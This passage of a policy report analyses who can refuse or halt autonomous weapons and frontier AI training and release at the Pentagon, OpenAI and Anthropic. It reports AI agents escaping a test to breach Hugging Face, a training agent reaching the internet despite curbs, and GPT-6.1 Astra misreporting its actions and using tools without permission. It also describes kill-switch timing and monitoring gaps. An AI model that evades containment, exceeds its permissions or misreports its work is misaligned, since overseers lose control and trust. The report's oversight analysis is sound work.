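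In the directive's flow chart, a review that doesn't end in approval leads to the instruction not to develop or field the system, which is a sound default. All three reviewers must approve, so a weapon can't go ahead if one approval is lost in transit. This is the safer of the two communication rules that Sah and Stiglitz compared. The Pentagon also addresses a problem with approving AI like a drug by requiring a new review when changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment take it substantially outside what the reviewers approved, although someone still has to decide what counts as substantial.

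Independence is weaker, because all three signers work for the secretary and the deputy secretary can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who sign at either review may request the waiver, so a signer whose colleague has refused can ask the deputy secretary to set the requirement aside. The waiver clause has no expiry date and does not require a review afterwards. The directive's separate testing and legal requirements still apply to a weapon that receives a waiver, but Human Rights Watch (2023) fairly counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes.

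There is very little evidence of how the gates work in practice. Human Rights Watch recounts that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. This may be because the most autonomous projects were still experiments, or because developers designed weapons to fit the exemptions. In the second case, the gate would have influenced designs without any weapon being refused. Officials may also have interpreted the exemptions generously. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply without published decisions.

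Another gap in senior review has grown with AI software. A program that recommends targets to an operator is not an autonomous weapon, and a missile fired after the operator accepts a recommendation is semi-autonomous. An operator who approves hundreds of recommendations out of habit could therefore produce much the same result as an autonomous weapon without any senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

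### The directive in 2026

By 2026 the Pentagon's leaders wanted to change the directive. At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said that the budget request for the group developing autonomous weapons would rise from $225 million to $55 billion. She asked whether the rules were keeping pace. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Under Secretary Emil Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of the threat, the technology and lessons from the war with Iran. Michael holds the research post whose approval is needed at the first gate.

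In the June memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon policy to be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. The 2023 version could have stood for up to ten years. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the policy at the Pentagon, considered an update sensible because the technology was changing so fast. But he cautioned in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, that everything depended on the update's content, which was not yet known.

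It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems across the forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* covered the announcement without mentioning a new directive, which is only weak evidence that none existed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was setting deadlines for the command by December. The 2023 text is the latest version this report can examine with confidence, and its gates may already have changed.

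Other documents suggest the direction of any change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, described a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing the change. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

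Hegseth's memo of 28 September on counter-drone systems shows how an organisation can discourage refusal without forbidding it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Unlike under the 1938 drug law, silence does not count as approval. But refusing now takes more work and attracts attention from senior officials. That may be right for a base under drone attack, where delay can kill people. If the Pentagon applied the same procedure to weapons that seek out and attack people, reviewers would have to justify a refusal when doubt alone ought to be enough.

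The administration has also tried to take away suppliers' ability to refuse. Nguyen and Horowitz recount that the AI company Anthropic would not drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which troops depend. This instruction has a sound military reason, since a supplier's off switch could fail or fall into enemy hands during a battle. The instruction also means that any refusal has to come from within the government.

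Congress could make such a refusal harder to remove. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 with rules on autonomous weapons that emphasise human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules would bind nobody unless the bill became law. The Pentagon would then need Congress to change them, whereas it can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself.

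## How OpenAI decides whether to train and release a model

OpenAI, like the Pentagon, works under approval rules that it wrote and can rewrite. Since 2023 it has published the conditions under which it would hold back a model. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the go/no-go decision. A safety group advises him, and the board can reverse the decision. Refusals do happen. In September 2026 the company scrapped the release of a finished model and, separately, stopped training its most capable models. It is much less clear whether anyone could enforce a refusal if the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

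### The joint board with Microsoft and OpenAI's own directors

OpenAI's first approval body for releases was the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran with Microsoft, its largest investor. OpenAI said in autumn 2023 that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model above that level. The board did not consider whether to train a model.

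Each company therefore needed approval from a body that it did not control alone, which made the check more independent than most later arrangements. Enforcement was weaker. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Microsoft had the model and the customers, so the board could not prevent the test, just as the FAA could not keep SpaceX's rocket on the ground. A company can also easily regard a small test as something less than deployment, as Merrell did when it treated its thalidomide samples as research.

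In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four left the board. The dispute was not about a particular release, but its outcome could make later directors more reluctant to overrule him.

A month later, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions. According to SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks*, the company would score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after accounting for safeguards. It could release only models that scored medium or lower, and continue developing only those that scored high or lower.

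In September 2024 the board's Safety and Security Committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Under the terms they agreed, the committee sits under the nonprofit that controls the company and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI can't quietly rewrite this agreement as it can its own framework. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who could halt a release were largely also responsible for the business.

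A later appointee, Paul Christiano, looks more independent. He is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, and he joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, with only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that a day later Christiano said publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is willing to disagree with the company in public, but he is only one member of the committee.

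### From a capability to a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025 version) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the harm would happen at once or have no feasible remedy. Irreversibility therefore helps determine which risks are subject to a go/no-go decision. A sudden harm meets this last criterion even if it is repairable, but a slow harm that somebody could still remedy doesn't, however large it might become.

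OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research, including research on the system itself. It dropped one of the 2023 categories, persuasion, because it judged that the risks from persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model helps a novice make a known threat, while a Critical one might help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended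 critical systems and write working exploits without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal. In self-improvement, one sign of a Critical model is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. For every Critical threshold, OpenAI adds an instruction to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

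The review covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, major new agents even if only its staff will use them, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, such as when OpenAI publishes the weights. The last rule resembles the Pentagon's requirement for a new review of altered weapons.

Staff run automated tests on the model, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and they treat its score as a minimum because users may later get better results from the model than the testers did. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

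If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise it asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower access. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove in 1986 that launching Challenger was unsafe. OpenAI also says the group "will strive" to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which nudges reviewers away from refusing outright.

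OpenAI's rules also allow it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it can rigorously confirm that this has happened and if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

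### What Appendix B lets each body do

The framework's Appendix B sets out the powers exactly.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Review the reports, assess the remaining risk and recommend a course | Leadership can reject the recommendation or decide without it |
| The group's chair | Make any final decisions the group needs | Leadership appoints the chair, and the role is expected to rotate |
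| Leadership (the chief executive or a designated person) | Make every go/no-go decision, accept remaining risk and appoint the group | The board can reverse a decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | See the processes, review decisions and demand reports | Appendix B does not make its approval a condition of release |
| Board of directors | Reverse a decision or order a different course | It has to find out and act in time |

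The Safety Advisory Group is an adviser in the same sense as NASA's weather team. Its members serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. The group advises the person who picks its members, whereas NASA's technical authorities report separately from the managers whose work they check.

OpenAI also says the group cannot "filibuster". If the group hasn't finished, leadership may go ahead without it, so a lack of response from the safety reviewers doesn't count as a refusal. OpenAI has a fair reason for this clause, since an advisory panel that could block a decision by never meeting would have a veto that nobody had given it. But OpenAI could require leadership to wait for a recommendation and still let them overrule it.

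In the appendix, only the board has a veto, which lets it reverse decisions that leadership has already made. That may be enough for a hosted model, but not for published weights. Leadership also decides whether to change the framework, after hearing the group's recommendation. The same person can therefore choose the reviewers, make the decision and change the criteria.

The length of safety reviews is another concern. When the 2025 version appeared, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can speed up testing, but it doesn't give the group more time to consider surprising results.

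### Deciding how much remaining risk to accept

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The code requires a developer to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before proceeding. OpenAI said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases the decision on residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. If this risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk. If the risk is within that level, with a safety margin, the company may approve further development and internal use, and may deploy the model. It must also record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning.

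That last requirement is useful because a later reviewer can see from it when to reopen the decision. Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters did not specify when they should be reconsidered.

The newer document also covers smaller disasters, with a threshold of a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would meet this threshold but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. The newer document adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks, although OpenAI calls much of its work on both exploratory.

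OpenAI describes tiers of capability and makes a "holistic" judgement about the remaining risk, but it gives no single figure for how much risk is acceptable. Because the FAA sets a numerical limit on expected casualties, outsiders could see that SpaceX had exceeded it. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a language model with much confidence, so a numerical limit might be falsely precise. Without one, though, outsiders can't easily show that OpenAI broke its own rule.

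### Astra and the order to halt

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the rule on Critical capabilities. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, because evaluations suggested the model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the work was still on hold on 18 August, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The incident in the title is the July breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

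OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It judged that a suitably equipped Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended that day's press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026).

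On the public evidence, OpenAI seems to have kept to the wording of its rule, even with a release two days after the designation. The rule orders a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and the announcement of 1 September had a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI had also paused work 25 days before the designation, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, which was more cautious than the rule required.

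OpenAI's process still fell some way short of the procedure that the framework led readers to expect. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it was still looking to revise the framework, and the September announcement linked to the April 2025 version. So the company appears to have settled what a Critical model needs while it had one waiting for release. A standard written then is subject to commercial pressure that would not have affected one written a year earlier. OpenAI had shown Astra to important business customers in early August, according to a Time report summarised in 董's *OpenAI押注Astra*. Executives told Time, which published the report on 26 August, eight days before the launch, that the launch depended on a new safety review, and they would not estimate a date.

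The rule itself also has a problem, because OpenAI can establish that a model is Critical only by testing one that already has the capability or is close to having it. Ordering a stop to development then prevents further gains but can't prevent the dangerous model from existing. The framework allows an earlier review at a checkpoint during training if forecasts justify one. For a capability that would be dangerous inside the company, that review would have to come well before the model reaches the threshold.

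### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the successor was less honest with users about which actions it had taken and more prone to continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The interview appears in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which praises the decision.

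This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, since the company had a model nearly ready, found a problem and said so in public. It is weaker evidence about who can refuse. Altman said the decision was the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites it as a case of holding back a model to meet safety standards. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a model that misreports its own actions is both a bad product and a safety risk. OpenAI therefore had commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back, and no one had to overrule anyone else to do so.

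OpenAI also gave up fairly little by refusing. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and hoped to train later models from the same base, so it lost one version and some weeks. The harder test would be a model that customers badly want and that behaves well in ordinary use, but that the Safety Advisory Group considers too dangerous.

### Eleven days without training

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on the internet, although OpenAI had meant to cut the agent off from the live network. The run's safety case assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff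 were confused about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further security tests. It also decided never to resume training the model that had got out, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

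The pause had better terms than many others because they specified what engineers had to find out before training could resume. The company also gave up one model for good, which was a real loss. Still, OpenAI itself imposed the pause, set the conditions and judged when it had met them.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the stop lasted 11 days, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The incident happened 11 days before 1 October. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the affected run, so some of its other models may have been idle for less than 11 days.

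### Refusing a run and stopping one

A company can refuse a training run before it begins or stop it later, but stopping a run does not undo what it has already done. When staff ended the September run, the agent had already sent questions to an outside service, and these could not be taken back. If an agent had instead copied a model's weights to an outside server, the copy would still have been there after the run was stopped.

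OpenAI's main tool for refusing a run is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those in the aviation and nuclear industries, "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

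The September incident shows why that caution is reasonable. The run had a safety case, but it rested on a false assumption about the network. A reviewer could not have found this error by checking the argument's logic, so someone had to attack the actual system. OpenAI now recommends such attacks on its sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train), using models from partway through its frontier training runs.

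The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment. They therefore also leave out pretraining, the earlier and often very expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Neither the guidelines nor the Preparedness Framework requires a named person to approve the start of pretraining. Pretraining gives a model no tools to misuse, so the immediate danger is smaller, but a company that has paid for it has a strong reason to want the later stages to go ahead.

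OpenAI has separate reviews for deployment. In its post of 18 November, it divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment to everyone else, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. This is a real improvement on reviewing a model only before public release. Models deployed internally may have access to the internet and to the company's messages and code, so a misaligned one could do serious damage before any customer had used it.

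OpenAI states that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This wording would allow a model to move from research to internal use without either body looking at it.

### Control Room

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, its software requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

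OpenAI says the last output can come up to 35 seconds after the order. To handle the volume of requests, the system briefly stores each permission instead of rechecking it every time, so a job can keep using a stored permission until that permission expires. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Placing the control in the inference engine is sound design because researchers write and rewrite the code for their own jobs, and a stop that relied on each job to shut itself down would fail whenever somebody forgot to include it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job may keep running but can't get anything more from the model. This stops the model from choosing new actions, although a program it had already written and started might keep running.

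Control Room also fails closed, meaning the engines deny every request if the service breaks down or an attacker disables it. It therefore follows the safer of Sah and Stiglitz's two communication rules. According to The Insider, this mode already covered frontier research in November, and OpenAI was extending it to other jobs within days.

Once a job has permission, it continues by default until a person or monitor objects. Control Room therefore puts a human in the loop at the start, to approve the safety case, and on the loop for the rest of the run.

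The 35 seconds also measure only part of the delay, because the clock starts with the decision to intervene, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. In August OpenAI described a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it took that long and a person then needed ten minutes to decide, the model could act for more than 40 minutes, and Control Room would account for about 1.4% of that time. In September most of the delay came from confusion about whether the run should stop, which a faster switch would not have resolved. A rule that an alert of a certain severity stops the run until a person restarts it would help more, because the model would stay stopped while people decided. OpenAI's guidelines take a step toward this by recommending that a serious alert automatically pause the run and page someone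 on call. A monitoring model can also now order Control Room on its own to stop a job.

CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed independent tests of the 35-second figure, how often it has used the system, or how many of the stops were false alarms. The number of false alarms would be particularly useful to know, because if most stops are mistakes, researchers will press for a higher threshold and the system will gradually stop catching real problems.

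### What outside assessors may see

After the Hugging Face breach, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November 2026, the company named four organisations for the first stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

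Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her objections, along with Apollo's disclosure that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must inform the company before having a substantive conversation.

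OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also stressed that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools, including unreleased ones. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they have learned informally. Some limits are justified, because OpenAI has to protect its customers' data and its model weights from outsiders as well as attackers.

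But the rule about unapproved employees affects the information that matters most. An employee with a worry like Boisjoly's, which never reached the top of NASA, would hesitate to approach an assessor who has to tell the company first. Three OpenAI safety employees who lost their jobs later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach, so he had unusually direct knowledge of what investigators need. He said Altman had overpromised in September and the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise, though as a dismissed employee he may hold a grudge.

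GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper by Charnock and colleagues, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. OpenAI's assessors may publish their findings after the company has removed confidential information. This gives them influence, because a damning report before a launch would embarrass the company, but none of the arrangements described lets an assessor stop a training run or delay a release.

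California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro reports that he also blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These are allegations, and the figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was. A company that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

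In its post of 18 November, OpenAI says it is pacing development and accepting slower releases in return for confidence in its safeguards. The pauses of August and September partly support this, although both followed incidents. Like the FAA's suspension of SpaceX's tests, a lawsuit has the weakness of taking effect after the event. But Altman can't dismiss the attorney general, which gives a lawsuit one advantage over everything in the Preparedness Framework.

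### A limit for the whole industry

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that each show it has sufficient safeguards before building a more powerful system. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They also cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause. If every developer had to stop at the same point, a cautious company could refuse to continue without falling behind, and one reckless company could not decide the outcome for everyone.

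The proposal combines perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other evaluations. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and a developer can track it throughout training, so it could trigger a refusal before a dangerous capability appears. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

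The proposal also does not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Unless someone outside the companies can check the measurements and forbid the next training run, each developer would still decide for itself whether it had reached the limit.

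## How Anthropic decides whether to scale, use and release a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also judges for itself whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. In February 2026 it dropped a general pledge not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In November it nevertheless announced that it had postponed a training run, delayed its own staff's full use of a model and paused public releases. The company can evidently refuse, but under its own rules the refusal usually has to come from the chief executive or one of his employees.

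### Who approves and who finds out afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the version in force in late 2026. It is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it must explain what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

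Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for gaps in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

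The experts and commenters therefore only advise. The policy requires approval from both Amodei and the officer, which most naturally means that either can refuse, though it has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer's refusal is less secure, because nothing in the policy prevents Amodei from appointing a different officer.

After Amodei and the officer approve the report, they send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the Trust as a group of people with no financial interest in the company, and in 2023 it planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. Ordinarily, directors and trustees learn of the decision after it has been made. The board could still dismiss Amodei, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, but dismissing him would be a clumsy way to delay one model.

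The board and the Trust do get a veto in one situation. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a developer's model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. A veto is sensible here because a company that wants to release a model can usually find a rival to cite. But the policy does not assign anyone to decide whether the argument played a major role. If Amodei and the officer justified the same decision on other grounds, they would not need anyone else's approval.

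The Trust gained more powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of versions. It can require an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see an almost complete text, and they publish their conclusions. But Anthropic doesn't need their agreement. It gives them 30 days, and it may send them the report up to a week after the board and the Trust receive it, so their comments could arrive five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it may later require the outside review to come before the decision.

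Anthropic's rules on internal information are better. At least 200 employees must see the complete Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a board member. An engineer in Boisjoly's position could reach the top of the company without going through the managers he disagreed with.

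### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, a model had to be either well below a set of danger thresholds or protected by stronger safeguards. Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If the company could not introduce the safeguards immediately, it was allowed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means in the meantime.

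In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. The difference is clearest for models that could replace the few experts able to create new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not get significant help from the model or from stolen weights. Anthropic itself promises safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use.

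Anthropic argues that a company pausing alone might make the world less safe. If it paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

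Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, meaning models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and it must match their safeguards before continuing.

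Neither situation is likely to come up often. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead would be unusual. The second promise lapses if even one competitor lacks strong safeguards. If Anthropic had five competitors, and each independently had a 70% chance of having them, all five would have them about 17% of the time.

Anthropic also decides whether a model counts as highly capable. In late 2026, METR, a research group that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. One of Anthropic's tests for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the rate of progress.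 That test covers AI capabilities in general and compares the current pace with the fastest one before AI contributed much to research, so METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has met it. But the estimate suggests that the decision is no longer hypothetical. In July, Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors kept the overall pace steady.

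Critics questioned the value of such promises well before version 3.0. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promise had disappeared. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic later said it had defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to give early warning. It asked what a commitment means "if it can be walked back without public scrutiny".

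The same objection applies more strongly to dropping the pledge to pause. The pledge would have mattered most when a pause was expensive and rivals were close, but Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping it. That reason also depends on rivals being more careless than Anthropic, which every developer can believe about the others. In Anthropic's defence, a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to say so in advance. But without the pledge, employees who think a model is too dangerous have no rule that settles the matter and must persuade Amodei or the officer each time.

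Changing the policy is slightly harder than at OpenAI. Amodei and the officer propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may have no chance to object beforehand. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

### Withholding Mythos and delaying Fable

Anthropic's best-known refusal was its decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes the decision as voluntary and says the company had kept the model from the public for four months, with no end in sight. Anthropic's policy does not rule out such a decision, and version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if no rule requires it.

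Restricting access left Anthropic free to widen it later. By November, the company had released updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines of models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

AI Futures Notes reports that the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable to delay its deployment, and treats this as an example of holding a model back until it passes safety tests. The government's refusal was more independent than any that Anthropic's own policy provides for, because neither Amodei nor the board could overrule it. But export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose, because they exist to restrict foreign access to technology.

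AI Futures Notes warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. A company that withholds a model for four months can spend those months using it to build a better one. When the company released a model, the public would face a larger jump in capability, and outsiders would have had less time to prepare.

### The gate before internal use

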